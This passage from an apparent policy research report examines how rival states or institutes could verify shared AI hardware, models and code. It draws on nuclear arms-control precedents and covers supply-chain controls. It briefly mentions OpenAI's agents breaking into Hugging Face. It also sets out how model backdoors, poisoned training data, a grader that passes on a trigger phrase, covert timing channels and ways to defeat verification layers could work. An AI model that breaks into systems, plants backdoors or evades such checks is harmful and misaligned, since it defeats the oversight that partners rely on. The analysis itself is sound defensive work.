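A proposal to track future chips is a reason to ask questions but not evidence that Nvidia had already added tracking to the H20. The regulator published no technical findings with its summons. Nvidia's denial is also difficult to verify, because inspectors cannot easily prove that a finished chip contains no hidden circuit.

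Americans have the same suspicion about Chinese hardware. In *Does Mythos change cyber risk on Chinese hardware?*, Eoyang argues that new AI models make backdoors harder to hide, and that a manufacturer caught keeping one for its government would permanently lose its customers' trust. The risk of losing that trust also gives Nvidia, which sells chips around the world, a strong reason to avoid backdoors. Her argument about detection applies better to software and firmware, which an AI model can read, than to circuits inside a chip. According to an editor's note in her article, it is unclear whether next year's models could create flaws that this year's models cannot find.

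### Chinese models under other names

Some governments respond to these suspicions by banning products from a particular country or company. Research by the American technology company Cisco suggests that such bans can miss a lot, because country-of-origin labels can hide the older models a product depends on, the behaviour it inherited from them, and possible security risks (Townsend, 2026, *Think You've Eliminated Chinese AI?*).

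Luria lists several products that would appear Western but are built on Chinese models. The coding model of the American company Cursor and a new model from the legal AI company Harvey both started from Kimi, and Thomson Reuters' own model descends from Alibaba's Qwen. Further training by a Western company may not remove a behaviour that is in the original weights.

A model can also acquire another model's behaviour without sharing its weights. CrowdStrike tested a smaller model that DeepSeek had made by training Llama, an American model, on the answers of DeepSeek-R1. The smaller model had largely the same biases as DeepSeek-R1, often in a more extreme form. Someone who checked only where the original weights came from would have classed it as American. If Anthropic's accusations of distillation are correct, some Chinese models have also learned from an American one.

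The Indian Express reports that in October the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and barred them from buying services developed using DeepSeek. To apply the purchasing ban, an agency would need to know which models a supplier had used, including any whose answers the supplier had used for training. Suppliers' component records could provide this information if they were accurate.

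A model's country of origin is also a poor guide to whether it is useful for security. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face found an American model unhelpful for defence because of its restrictions and turned to a Chinese open model, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026).

### Tests that could separate the explanations

A test helps to establish intent only if its result is more likely under one explanation than another. Suppose, for illustration, that investigators think there is a 10 per cent chance that a developer planted a flaw and a 90 per cent chance that it was an accident. If a gap between American and Chinese customers is equally likely under either explanation, finding one leaves the chance of planting at 10 per cent. A result four times as likely under planting would raise it to about 31 per cent. Repeating a test that cannot separate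 the explanations therefore provides little evidence of intent.

The table gives the results that each explanation would lead investigators to expect.

| Explanation | Prompts naming other countries | Model versions | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaw | Worse code only for chosen targets | Gap appears when someone adds the flaw | Insecure code paired with those targets, unless someone edited the weights directly |
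| Side effect of political training | Worse code for customers linked to sensitive subjects | Gap appears after political training | Political examples, but no insecure code tied to customers |
| Pattern in public code | Differences that do not follow Chinese policy | Gap already present after pre-training | Poorer code near certain words or organisations |
| Chance | No consistent pattern | Gap comes and goes | Nothing relevant |

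Neutral countries would be the easiest addition to these tests. Hirundo compared the American contractor with a Chinese one and with prompts that named no country, but did not include a contractor from a country such as Brazil or Switzerland. If the model wrote code as poor for a Swiss contractor as for the American one, hostility towards the United States would be a weak explanation. Booz Allen used Russia in its refusal tests, but none of its 27 short customer descriptions is of a Russian customer.

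Comparing versions of a model could show when a gap first appeared. An investigator would give the same prompts to the model after pre-training, after each later stage of training, and after the next release. This requires the intermediate versions, which a developer may not publish. An attacker could also add a flaw during political training to make it look like a side effect of that training.

Training data could be the best evidence, and partners in a joint project are better placed to examine it than users of an imported product. Qwen3-Coder's public weights let outsiders run and edit the model, but do not include the examples Alibaba trained it on. Partners who keep the data and every intermediate version of their model can search the data for insecure code paired with one country's name, then train a small model without those examples to see whether the gap disappears.

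Researchers with no product to sell should also repeat the tests. Hirundo's sample was fairly small. If the true rates are 70 and 59 per cent, another experiment with 190 apps for each customer would have only about a 60 per cent chance of finding a statistically significant gap. With about 290 apps for each customer, the chance would be 80 per cent. The researchers would need to choose their measure and comparisons beforehand. They would also need to use many more of BaxBench's 392 tasks, because a gap on one kind of web service may not exist on others.

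## Inspection equipment that rival states must both trust

As with Nvidia's H20 chip, it is hard to prove that a nuclear inspector's measuring device has no hidden function. Scientists from rival states have worked together on this problem since the 1980s.

Suppose a country declares that a sealed container holds plutonium from one of its warheads, and a rival sends inspectors to check. The plutonium's exact composition is secret, so the host country fears the detector will reveal it. The inspectors fear the host has altered the detector to confirm whatever the host declared.

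*Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) separates two tasks. Equipment certification assures the host that a measuring device is safe to admit and reveals nothing beyond the agreed information. Equipment authentication assures the inspecting party that the device reports truthfully and that nobody has altered it.

MacArthur and colleagues, who worked at the American nuclear weapons laboratory in Los Alamos, consider either task fairly easy by itself. Doing both is hard because each side wants to be the last to examine the device in private. Once the other side has finished its checks, the host can make the device give false readings, or the inspectors can add a hidden transmitter.

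### Measuring a rival's explosions

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The US Senate did not approve it until 1990, partly because some senators doubted that the United States could measure Soviet explosions accurately.

Both countries had planned to rely on distant seismometers, but seismic readings depend on the rock that the waves pass through. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) describes an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska in 1965. A formula based on tests in Nevada gave a yield of 300 kilotons. Nobody had tampered with the seismometers, so inspectors can misread even an authentic device if they calibrated it under different conditions.

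The United States preferred to measure nuclear tests with CORRTEX, a system that used a cable buried about nine metres from the hole containing the bomb, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Open Nuclear Test Facility to U.S. Scientists*. The explosion crushes the cable, and its power can be calculated from how fast the cable shortens. The host therefore had to let a rival run electronic equipment close to one of its nuclear weapons.

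In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, Soviet and American scientists measured one nuclear explosion in Nevada and one at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan. The Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat* reports that the Nevada explosion cost $25 million and served only to demonstrate the measuring equipment. *In 1988, Soviet and American inspectors swapped places* (2014) reports that the Americans flew two identical instrument trailers to Semipalatinsk, although they needed only one. The Soviets insisted on choosing between them at random, presumably to guard against tampering.

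The two governments then wrote this precaution into the treaty's verification protocol, which allowed the inspecting country to deliver two identical sets of equipment in sealed containers. The host chose one for the measurement and added its own seals. It could then examine the other set for up to 30 days with no foreign staff present. For the sensing cables, the host first mixed the parts of the two sets and assembled two new sets from them. Each side removed its seals only while the other watched.

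The host never opened the inspectors' main electronics, but it could closely examine an apparently identical set. If the inspecting country hid a transmitter in one set, the host had an even chance of examining that set. If the country hid transmitters in both, the host was certain to examine one. The host also supplied a device, of a type both sides had approved, that blocked any cable signal unrelated to the measurement.

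An American statement on the day of the Semipalatinsk test, published by the Reagan Library (1988), claimed that the experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective and non-intrusive, but the government was promoting its own preferred method. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* credits the project with making the treaty's ratification possible in 1990. Van der Vink and Paine argue instead that seismic methods were already good enough, and that American officials who opposed further limits on testing exaggerated the uncertainties. On their account, better equipment mainly took away an excuse for delaying the treaty, rather than solving a technical problem that had held it up.

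Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical delegation in Nevada, thought the main result was the chance to get to know American physicists, rather than the procedures or the equipment.

### A device that answers only yes or no

CORRTEX had to reveal only the size of an explosion. A detector that examines warhead plutonium collects secret data in normal operation, so the host needs a way to keep most of the readings from the inspectors.

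The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked on this problem from 1996 to 2002 in the Trilateral Initiative. They developed an information barrier, a device that surrounds the detector and its computer and shows only an agreed answer. *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) lists three things the equipment was to check: whether the container held plutonium, whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1, as in weapons material, and whether there was more plutonium than an agreed amount.

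Three yes-or-no answers reveal little as long as the agreed amount stays fixed. If inspectors could repeat the last question with different amounts, each answer could halve the range of possible masses. Ten such answers would narrow the range to about a thousandth of its original size, so the questions need as much protection as the readings.

The design used ordinary detectors inside a shielded enclosure. It stored its programs in read-only memory and the secret readings in memory that lost its contents when the power went off. It had no hard drives, and operators had only a few simple switches. If anyone opened the system during a secret measurement, a separate circuit cut the power.

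Inspectors could also run the system in an open mode, with unclassified samples and all the readings on display. A dishonest host would want the device to measure correctly in this mode and give false answers in the secure one, with the choice of mode as the trigger. The designers therefore kept the measuring parts separate from the switches that set the mode, so that the measuring parts would work the same way in both modes.

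The material itself remains a possible trigger. Langner and colleagues point out that inspectors can test the device only with unclassified samples, which may be quite unlike the plutonium in warheads. A detector altered to respond to this difference could pass every test and still give false answers about warheads.

The barrier also made faults hard for its own builders to diagnose. American engineers demonstrated two prototypes, in 1999 and 2000. Both had intermittent faults that appeared only in secure mode, when no diagnostic information was available, and the engineers spent a lot of time looking for the causes. Langner and colleagues suggested showing error codes to the host alone, through a one-way connection that would assure inspectors the host was not tampering. Without such a change, inspectors might be unable to tell a fault from sabotage.

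VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative on the IAEA Verification* counts this way of checking classified plutonium among the project's most important results. The initiative ended when the political climate changed in the United States and Russia, but scientists continued the technical work and demonstrated another prototype in 2009.

### The British and Norwegian device

The United Kingdom and Norway began building an information barrier together in 2007. Because only the United Kingdom has nuclear weapons, its scientists could not share anything that might help someone make one. The partners designed their first version around a non-sensitive substitute, cobalt-60, which let them discuss every technical problem freely, according to the UK government's *UK arms control verification programme*.

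Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) describes a light, battery-powered device, made from standard electronic parts, that checks whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 is above an agreed threshold. In 2012 the team tested it at Dounreay in Scotland on plutonium samples of a few hundred grams. They then improved its calculations and tested it again in 2014 on internationally recognised samples.

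The team wrote the software twice, once in Ada and once in assembly code, to see which version would be easier to authenticate. Ada is a programming language that people can read fairly easily, but a program called a compiler must translate it into machine instructions, so an inspector has to trust the compiler too. Assembly code is tedious to read but much closer to the final instructions. In the XZ attack, part of the malicious code entered only when someone built the program, which shows why the translation is important.

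A trustworthy device can still be useless if the inspectors know too little about the site. In a December 2010 exercise, Norwegians played inspectors visiting a nuclear site in a fictional country, and British staff played the hosts. The hosts, told to put security first, withheld the building plans and would not discuss how the containers were made. The inspectors could not judge how well their seals and detector would work, or whether the hosts could fool the detector. They left without a suitable plan for inspecting the site.

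Norway and the United Kingdom call their device a research tool and say that using it in a real inspection would be challenging. Authenticating the equipment to both sides' satisfaction and then guarding it against tampering remained elaborate and slow. They also had not settled how to interpret a pass or fail result when only the host country knows what is in the container.

They distinguish trust from confidence. A state may trust its partner to keep a promise but have little confidence that it would notice if the partner broke it. Inspectors who get on well with their hosts may mistake trust for confidence. The friendships that Mikhailov valued built trust, but they could not show whether a detector's readings were accurate.

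Such work has since spread to more countries. A partnership of 30 countries and the European Union, launched in 2014, studies how to verify nuclear disarmament, according to the European Leadership Network's *10 at 10*.

### Joint design and random selection

MacArthur and colleagues propose a procedure in which the host is the last to examine the equipment privately and the inspectors make the final choice.

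1. Both sides design the device together, and each keeps an identical reference copy.
2. The host examines several finished devices in private and certifies them.
3. The inspectors choose one at random for the inspection and one or more others to take home. Both sides seal the rest as spares.
4. The inspectors examine the devices they took home and compare them with the agreed design.
5. Both sides test the chosen device at the host's site.
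6. They use it for the inspection.

While the host examines the devices in private, it cannot know which ones the inspectors will use and which they will take apart. Once the inspectors have chosen a device to use, they have to keep it under seal or in sight, or the host could alter it.

The equipment itself has to be easy to inspect. MacArthur and colleagues want simple, separate parts with no unnecessary functions, cabinets with windows, and documents so complete that an outsider could build a copy. They also want both sides to reject any "black box", a part that one of them does not fully understand. Most of these rules help both the host and the inspectors, because a simple device has fewer places for either to hide something.

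Suppose the host alters 2 of 10 devices and the inspectors take 3 at random to examine. There are 120 ways to choose 3 devices from 10, and 56 of them include only unaltered ones. The chance of taking at least one altered device is therefore

1 − 56/120 ≈ 0.53

The inspectors must then recognise the alteration. If they have a 50 per cent chance of recognising it in each altered device they examine, the overall chance of discovery falls to 28 per cent.

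The host gains only if the inspectors also use an altered device. In the table, they examine three devices, recognise every alteration in them, and use one of the other seven.

| Devices altered out of 10 | Chance of discovery | Chance that an altered device is used without discovery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 53% | 13.3% |
| 3 | 71% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 92% | 6.0% |
| 10 | 100% | 0% |

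Altering more devices makes the inspectors more likely to use an altered one, but also more likely to take one apart. If they recognise every alteration in the devices they take apart, the host's chance of success is at most 13.3 per cent. If they recognise only half, the host does best by altering five devices, which succeeds about 23 per cent of the time.

Discovery of an altered device would also implicate the host, which had all ten in private. Even the 28 per cent chance of discovery would then exceed the 20 per cent threshold in the earlier deterrence example. But the inspectors also have devices in private, so they could alter one in their laboratory and blame the host. The host would therefore want its staff present when the inspectors open the devices.

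Random selection gives no protection against a weakness in the agreed design, because every device has it. The inspectors could examine every device, find that each one matches its documents, and still use one with a "verification backdoor". The fixed values in the Dual EC random number generator were this kind of weakness. A partner worried about a dishonest co-designer has to look for weaknesses in the design itself, which is easier with a simple device.

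MacArthur and colleagues exclude such a partner from their analysis because they assume both sides want the agreement to work. They also say that random selection can become cumbersome and expensive, and that how to do it in practice is poorly understood. Testing at the host's site is another unsolved problem. The host owns all the plutonium and controls the building, so it would probably know which sample was in the device. Engineers could test the electronics with artificial signals instead, but this would not test the detectors.

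### Proposals for AI

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews systems for preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, limiting American and Russian arsenals, and detecting nuclear tests. The strongest system of each kind had no known major failure, although weaker ones had missed secret nuclear facilities. Baker concludes that the foreseeable problems of checking AI training could become as manageable as those of nuclear verification, but only if governments first develop secure inspection methods and start with a limited system.

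This record would not include violations that nobody noticed. The treaties on American and Russian arsenals also relied mostly on satellites and simple measurements during visits. Information barriers, which are more like a device for checking secret AI models, have no comparable history of use in real inspections.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of verification for projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. Each layer is meant to detect violations by itself, so that a weakness in one does not defeat the others. The last column of the table combines the paper's warnings with inferences about what a dishonest party might do.

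| Layer | How it would work | How a dishonest party might defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chips record their activity for confidential checks | A supplier alters the chips |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips, to compare with the declared work | A co-designer leaves a gap in the tap's design |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar instruments estimate how much computing took place | The host disguises forbidden work as declared work |
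| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | The host involves only a few loyal people |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in what staff tell them | Staff lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies and intercepted messages | The host keeps the work off monitored networks |

If each layer had a 30 per cent chance of detecting a violation and all six were independent, the chance that at least one would detect it would be

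1 − (1 − 0.3)⁶ ≈ 0.88

Baker and colleagues describe the layers as "largely independent", but both the taps and the sensors may depend on small computing clusters that all parties trust, where inspectors analyse the recorded data. A co-designer who put a backdoor in those clusters could defeat both layers. If the co-designer had also compromised the chips, only the three layers that rely on people would remain, and the chance of detection would fall to about 66 per cent. Multiple layers protect best when different parties build them from different components.

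Baker and colleagues suggest scanning a finished chip's circuits and checking that they match the written description of the design. This is the AI counterpart of comparing a detector with its documents. It could reveal circuits that a factory had added, such as the trojans in the HAMLOCK experiment, but not circuits that a designer had written into the description. They list the comparison among the unsolved research problems.

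According to the proposal, the chip features, taps and sensors will probably be open to evasion until there is substantial progress on preventing it. The layers that rely on people could start sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work. The proposal is based on published research and 18 expert interviews. When it was published in July 2025, many of the technologies it describes had not been built or had not faced determined attackers.

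### A guard processor beside each chip

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) assumes that the attackers will be well-funded, skilled states. One of the more promising ideas it reviews is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, in which a secure processor beside each AI chip would check that the chip was doing only permitted work. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory, compare them with the work the owner had declared, and control which other chips the chip could communicate with. An enclosure around the hardware could destroy the chip if anyone tried to tamper with it.

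Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. They thought most other mechanisms in their review needed years of research.

A dishonest co-designer could gain far more from a backdoor in a FlexHEG than from one in a radiation detector. The guard processor can read a model's weights in the chip's memory, and if it also controls the connections between chips, a hidden command could shut down a rival's data centre. Baker and colleagues recommend caution with any mechanism that can enforce rules as well as check them. They suggest requiring several parties to approve each use, though this helps only if the approval system has no backdoor of its own.

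The host would want an information barrier here too, so that the processor reported only whether the work was permitted. Even a yes-or-no answer can carry a secret if the device controls when the answer is sent. Suppose an altered device reports once a day and can do so at any second within a set hour. The choice among 3,600 times can convey nearly 12 bits a day, so the device could leak a 128-bit encryption key in 11 days. Leaking a large model's weights this way would take hundreds of millions of years. The host can close this channel by holding every report and releasing it at a fixed time, much as the Soviet and American hosts were allowed to filter signals on the CORRTEX cables.

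A simpler mechanism in Scher and Thiergart's review limits how much data can pass between groups of chips. A group of, say, 128 chips would have fast connections within the group but a very slow one to the outside. It could still answer users' questions but could not efficiently join other groups in a large training run. Inspectors would need physical access but would not have to see any code. Because such a limiter does less than a FlexHEG, both sides could check it more easily.

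### Where the nuclear comparison fails

The information barriers worked because their designers could keep them very simple. A radiation detector measures a few physical quantities that do not change from year to year. An AI chip has tens of billions of transistors and runs software that its maker and users keep changing, so neither side can expect to understand it fully. The rule against black boxes would therefore exclude most current AI hardware.

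Software updates are a particular problem. The Trilateral Initiative's designers put their programs in memory that nobody could rewrite, but a device that recognises permitted AI work may need new software whenever developers change their training methods or someone finds a security flaw. The test-ban protocol gave the host up to 45 days to decide whether to approve equipment. If an AI device needed a new version every month, each version would arrive before the host had to decide on the previous one.

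Designers could separate the parts that change from the device that records data. A small fixed device in the data centre could only record and sign data, which the partners could analyse later on computers they jointly controlled. They would then need to repeat the certification and random selection only when the recording device changed. The host would still have to trust the shared computers with secret data, and the inspectors would have to trust the software on them.

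The number of devices helps the inspectors in one respect. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, each with its own tap, and the host wants to hide a training run on 1,000 of them. It would have to alter about 1,000 taps. If the inspectors examined 30 taps at random, the chance that at least one of them was altered would be

1 − (1 − 0.1)³⁰ ≈ 0.96

Random sampling does little to help the host prevent theft. A single altered tap might be enough to steal an encryption key, and a random sample of 30 would include that tap only 0.3 per cent of the time. The host is safer if it controls every connection that leaves the building.

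Inspection equipment is harder for both sides to trust the longer it has to run. The CORRTEX equipment had to be secure for one explosion, and an information barrier for one series of measurements. A tap or guard processor would have to run in the host's data centre for months or years. The inspectors could not watch it constantly, so they would have to rely on seals, cameras and repeated visits. Scher and Thiergart think more physical access can often make up for missing technology, for example by letting inspectors count chips and install cameras. But more visits also create more opportunities for spying.

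## Checks on partners and controls on shared components

Institutions in joint AI projects usually check a partner before the work begins and then control what enters the shared system. Few of these projects have treaty inspectors or sealed equipment.

Checks on a partner, called due diligence, cover its identity, affiliations and legal status, and the sensitivity of the proposed work. According to Bucknall and colleagues, national guidance typically asks academics to consider whether someone could misuse the results and whether the partner has military links. Academics may also have to check sanctions lists for the partner's name and consult the US Commerce Control List, which names items subject to export controls, such as encryption software.

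### Rules in four countries

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has some of the most detailed rules. They apply to fundamental research, meaning basic and applied work that scientists ordinarily publish. Other controls, such as export licences, cover classified research and later development work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies*.

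Under its current rules, the Department of War (2026) reviews a researcher's links to foreign talent-recruitment programmes, funding sources, patents, and ties to organisations on any of 13 government lists. It will not fund a university to do fundamental research with a listed organisation, its employees or its equipment. For example, a laboratory could not spend the department's money on work that used a listed Chinese university's computing cluster. The department does not refuse funding because a researcher has written a paper with someone at a listed organisation in the past five years, but it expects steps to reduce the risk.

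These checks focus on senior people. They cover researchers who contribute significantly to a project and are essential to its success, and the definition of a foreign affiliation excludes students. A graduate student who can change shared code may therefore get less scrutiny than a professor who never opens it.

British universities can ask a government unit, the Research Collaboration Advice Team, about a proposed partnership. Many foreign researchers and postgraduate students also need a certificate from the Academic Technology Approval Scheme before they begin work in a sensitive technical subject.

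Germany leaves more of the decision to researchers and their institutions. The German Research Foundation, the main funder of university research, asks applicants to weigh the risks of each foreign partnership. Sending controlled technology outside the European Union still requires a licence, even if it is only a file attached to an email.

China restricts exports too. Its export control law covers technical data as well as goods, and its list of restricted technologies includes some AI techniques. Chinese data law also requires a security assessment before an organisation sends "important data" abroad. This requirement could hinder security checks in a joint project, because a foreign partner may need to inspect the training data for poisoned examples.

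Joint ventures also face investment reviews. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States examines foreign investments that could affect national security, and US rules have restricted some American investment in Chinese AI companies since January 2025. Britain and Germany require some buyers to notify the government before they take a large stake in certain AI companies. China reviews foreign investment in important information technology.

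Nearly all these rules concern what a partner might take away (knowledge, goods, data or control of a company), whereas a backdoor is something a partner puts in. The American ban on using listed organisations' equipment is an exception, since it keeps a possible source of tampering out of the project. But a partner can pass every other check without anyone asking which files it will be able to change. Bucknall and colleagues see a similar gap, noting that few existing tools address the risks specific to a given technology.

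### What the checks find and cost

On 17 August 2026, the Pentagon gave 30 American universities two weeks to audit their foreign partnerships or risk losing eligibility for research funding. The audits focused on a list of 130 institutions in China, Russia and Iran. Mondaq's *The Pentagon Gives 30 Universities Two Weeks To Audit* (2026) notes that the Pentagon had added prominent civilian universities to the list in July.

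The department announced in October that the audits had led to more than 80 "termination-related actions", according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Announces Research Security Mitigation Results From Academic Institutions*. Some of these ended relationships with organisations that were not on the list. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon* (2026) notes that news reports did not give the number involving listed organisations. The figure is evidence that universities acted on the order, but not that any partner had stolen or damaged anything, or that the remaining partners are safe.

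The American Council on Education, which represents university leaders, objected that the order implied wrongdoing without evidence. Its vice president Sarah Spreitzer said most members had moved away from listed partners in the years after the first list appeared, according to CityNews' *Pentagon orders audit of 30 universities' partnerships with foreign institutions* (2026). China Daily's *Pentagon list threatens US science edge* (2026) quotes experts who expect the longer list to substantially harm American research. China Daily is a state newspaper, but the basic point is hard to dispute, since a university that ends a harmless partnership as a precaution loses whatever it would have produced.

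Parallax Advanced Research, an American nonprofit, examined work funded by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which pays for high-risk research for US intelligence agencies. Since 2017, at least 14 IARPA projects have included researchers also affiliated with Chinese state laboratories, surveillance bodies, military units or nuclear weapons institutions, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *US Intel Funded Projects Riddled With Chinese Gov’t-Linked Researchers*.

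In one case, Chinese military researchers used speech datasets from an IARPA programme for a 2018 paper, and a researcher from the same military unit filed a related patent in China. In another, a 2023 paper from a quantum computing programme had a co-author from the organisation that develops China's nuclear weapons. Parallax concludes that Chinese agencies are deliberately trying to learn from IARPA's programmes. IARPA did not respond to requests for comment.

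These cases are evidence of affiliations and, in the speech example, of Chinese military use of American data. None of them involves a planted backdoor, altered data or a damaged result. It is also hard to tell from fourteen projects how common such links are without knowing how many projects IARPA funded in total. The report's co-author L.J. Eads founded a platform for mapping such research networks, according to ISDP, a Stockholm research institute, so he has a professional interest in the subject. That is no reason to doubt the affiliations, which others can check in published papers.

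A larger study by the Center for Research Security & Integrity, an American nonprofit, put US government funding for projects involving Chinese defence laboratories at $943.5 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Funded $1 Billion in Research With Chinese Labs, Report Says* (2026). The center acknowledges that separating defence laboratories from others that support military research may be "a semantic exercise". Any list will therefore leave out some institutions with military ties, and a list that included them all would cover a large part of Chinese science.

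Even research-security specialists may struggle to make these distinctions. In March, the chairman of the House China committee alleged that several universities or other recipients of American research-security grants had worked with scholars linked to the Chinese military, according to FDD's *Recipients of Federal Research Security Funding Partnered With Chinese Military Universities* (2026).

Sternstein (2026) reports in *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties* that the Pentagon's inspector general found only two overseers for 27,000 research awards. To review every award once in a year of 250 working days, each overseer would have to get through 54 a day. The department now plans to screen researchers by computer. If the software flagged 5 per cent of the awards, two people who each settled one a day would need almost three years to examine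 all 1,350.

False accusations are another drawback. Under the China Initiative, which began during Trump's first term, prosecutors charged dozens of ethnic Chinese scientists with fraud and later dropped nearly all the charges, according to Sternstein. GAO's *Research Security* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, found that five large funding agencies had not assessed whether their safeguards against discrimination worked. One agency, the National Institutes of Health, recorded 657 allegations of improper foreign influence, of which 570 involved China. We can't tell from the count alone how much of this is due to researchers' conduct and how much to where people looked.

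An accused scientist may also lack a strong defender. GAO reports that the research institution usually responds to an allegation, and that universities and civil society groups worry the institution will put its relationship with the funding agency ahead of defending the scientist.

The simplest part of due diligence, verifying who someone is, is probably also the most useful for preventing sabotage. An engineer with a verified name and employer faces a penalty that Jia Tan, the unidentified attacker in the XZ case, did not. Verification therefore raises a, the chance that victims identify the culprit, though it doesn't help them find the backdoor. Checking affiliations also gives some warning that a state could pressure a partner. These checks don't protect against an outsider who steals an honest partner's password, or an employee who develops a grievance a year later.

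### A code change on its way to two countries

Technical controls cover what these checks do not. In the hypothetical case of the two rival institutes, an engineer proposes adding 40 lines of code to the shared testing program. Each institute will run the new version near models it has shown to nobody else.

**Review.** The service that stores the code can refuse a change until a reviewer at each institute has approved it, and cancel the approvals if the author then alters a line. Suppose a careful reviewer has a 40 per cent chance of recognising a malicious change. Two who work independently would catch it 64 per cent of the time:

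1 − (1 − 0.4)² = 0.64

If two reviewers rely on each other and read less carefully, so that each has only a 20 per cent chance of catching an attack, together they catch it 36 per cent of the time, which is less often than one careful reviewer would. And if the author's whole institute is behind the attack, only the other institute's reviewer provides a check.

**Signatures.** Each engineer signs changes with a private key, ideally stored on a hardware device that never releases it. Anyone can then check which key approved a change and whether it has been altered since. A valid signature doesn't prove that the code is harmless or that the key's owner was the person using it. Tan's malicious releases, for example, carried valid signatures. Both institutes should keep a copy of the signed history so that neither can rewrite it alone.

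New code may rely on an outside package, which may rely on 20 more. The developer who discovered the LiteLLM attack had the package only because another tool depended on it. A software bill of materials lists each component, its version and its supplier. When someone exposes a malicious component, an institute can use the list to find out within minutes whether it has that component, though the list alone does not reveal which components are malicious.

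An attacker who controls the machine that turns the reviewed code into the finished program can add a backdoor that no reviewer will see. One defence is a reproducible build, in which the same code and tools always produce the same file, bit for bit. Developers have to remove accidental differences, such as those caused by the time of the build or the order in which the computer reads its files.

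Each institute can then rebuild the program on its own machines and compare digital fingerprints. If the fingerprints differ, neither installs the program until they know why. If each build machine independently had a 5 per cent chance of being under an attacker's control, the chance that both were would be 0.25 per cent. But a 1 per cent chance that someone had altered a compiler they both use would be four times as high. The institutes can test the compiler by rebuilding it from its source code with the help of a second, unrelated compiler and checking that the result matches the original.

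The build service should also sign a provenance record listing the code version and instructions it used and the file it produced. An institute can refuse any file without this record. This helps when an attacker steals the right to publish a package but cannot run the project's normal build.

**Model files.** The testing program might include a small AI model that grades written answers. The institutes can sign a list of fingerprints for all its files, so that a replaced or damaged file fails the check. They should also use a format that stores only numbers, because opening a file in some older formats can run code. The check detects changes made to the files after signing, but not a backdoor that was already in the weights or changes someone makes to the weights in a server's memory.

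**Installation.** Each institute can run the program on a machine without an internet connection and keep the secret model on another machine that accepts questions and returns answers, so the program never handles the weights. Even if the program reached them, smuggling out a terabyte of weights would take about 270 years if it could send out only 10 megabytes of results a day. A short encryption key would still fit easily within that limit. Isolation also does not prevent false scores. The backdoor in the invented case, which awards a pass when a certain phrase appears, works just as well offline.

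Neither the engineers who write code nor the automatic scanners that check its security need permission to publish it. Permissions that expire after each task limit what an attacker can do with stolen credentials. Publishing should require approval from one person at each institute.

**Withdrawal.** Either institute should be able to withdraw a release alone, even though both must agree to publish one. Withdrawal can return both sides to the last accepted version instead of switching the program off, so that neither partner can use this power to paralyse the project. The institutes also need a record of which tests used the withdrawn release, because they may have to repeat those tests.

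Waiting before installing a new version gives others time to find problems. A week's wait would have avoided the malicious LiteLLM versions, which the package index blocked within hours. It would not have been enough for XZ, where almost five weeks passed between the first malicious release and the public warning. Waiting works only if someone else installs the version sooner and examines it closely, so it does not help with a program that has only two users.

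Both institutes can agree to all these controls and still skip them when a deadline approaches. Having the software block any unsigned or unreviewed release is therefore safer than relying on a written policy.

### Why data and training need more than this

A programmer can read the instructions that determine what ordinary software does. A model learns its behaviour from data, so it can contain a backdoor even if its training code is flawless. Banerjee and Aarne note that security tools can flag a change to code, but poisoned examples can leave no obvious trace in the finished system.

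Partners can extend provenance records to data by noting who supplied each batch, where it came from, how they filtered it and which training run used it. They can also store a fingerprint of each batch to detect later changes, but this cannot show that the data was clean when it arrived. The records are more useful once investigators have found a poisoned document, because they can then search everything else from the same supplier and list the models trained on that data.

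Independent rebuilding is much harder with a model, partly because computers round numbers as they add them, so the total can depend on the order of addition. With three significant digits, for example, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves it at 1,000. But adding the two fours first gives 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010.

AI chips add many numbers at once, and the order can vary from run to run, which slightly changes the results. These differences grow over millions of steps, so even without tampering, two runs of the same training usually end with different weights. Developers can often get exactly the same result on the same type of chip with the same software if they fix the order of addition, the random numbers and the sequence of the data, but this usually slows training. Partners in rival countries may not have the same chips, since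 American export controls restrict which ones China can buy.

Cost is the other obstacle. Two institutes can both repeat a brief fine-tuning run, but few could afford to repeat a large pre-training run. They could instead save the model at regular intervals and repeat a random sample of the segments in between. If a partner has tampered with 10 of a run's 1,000 segments, repeating 50 at random has about a 40 per cent chance of including at least one of the 10. The other partner would have to repeat about 200 segments, a fifth of the run, for a 90 per cent chance.

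If the chips differ, the partners have to decide how large a mismatch to accept, and an attacker could try to keep a change within that margin. Choosing the random numbers together would prevent the backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues hide in a model's random starting weights.

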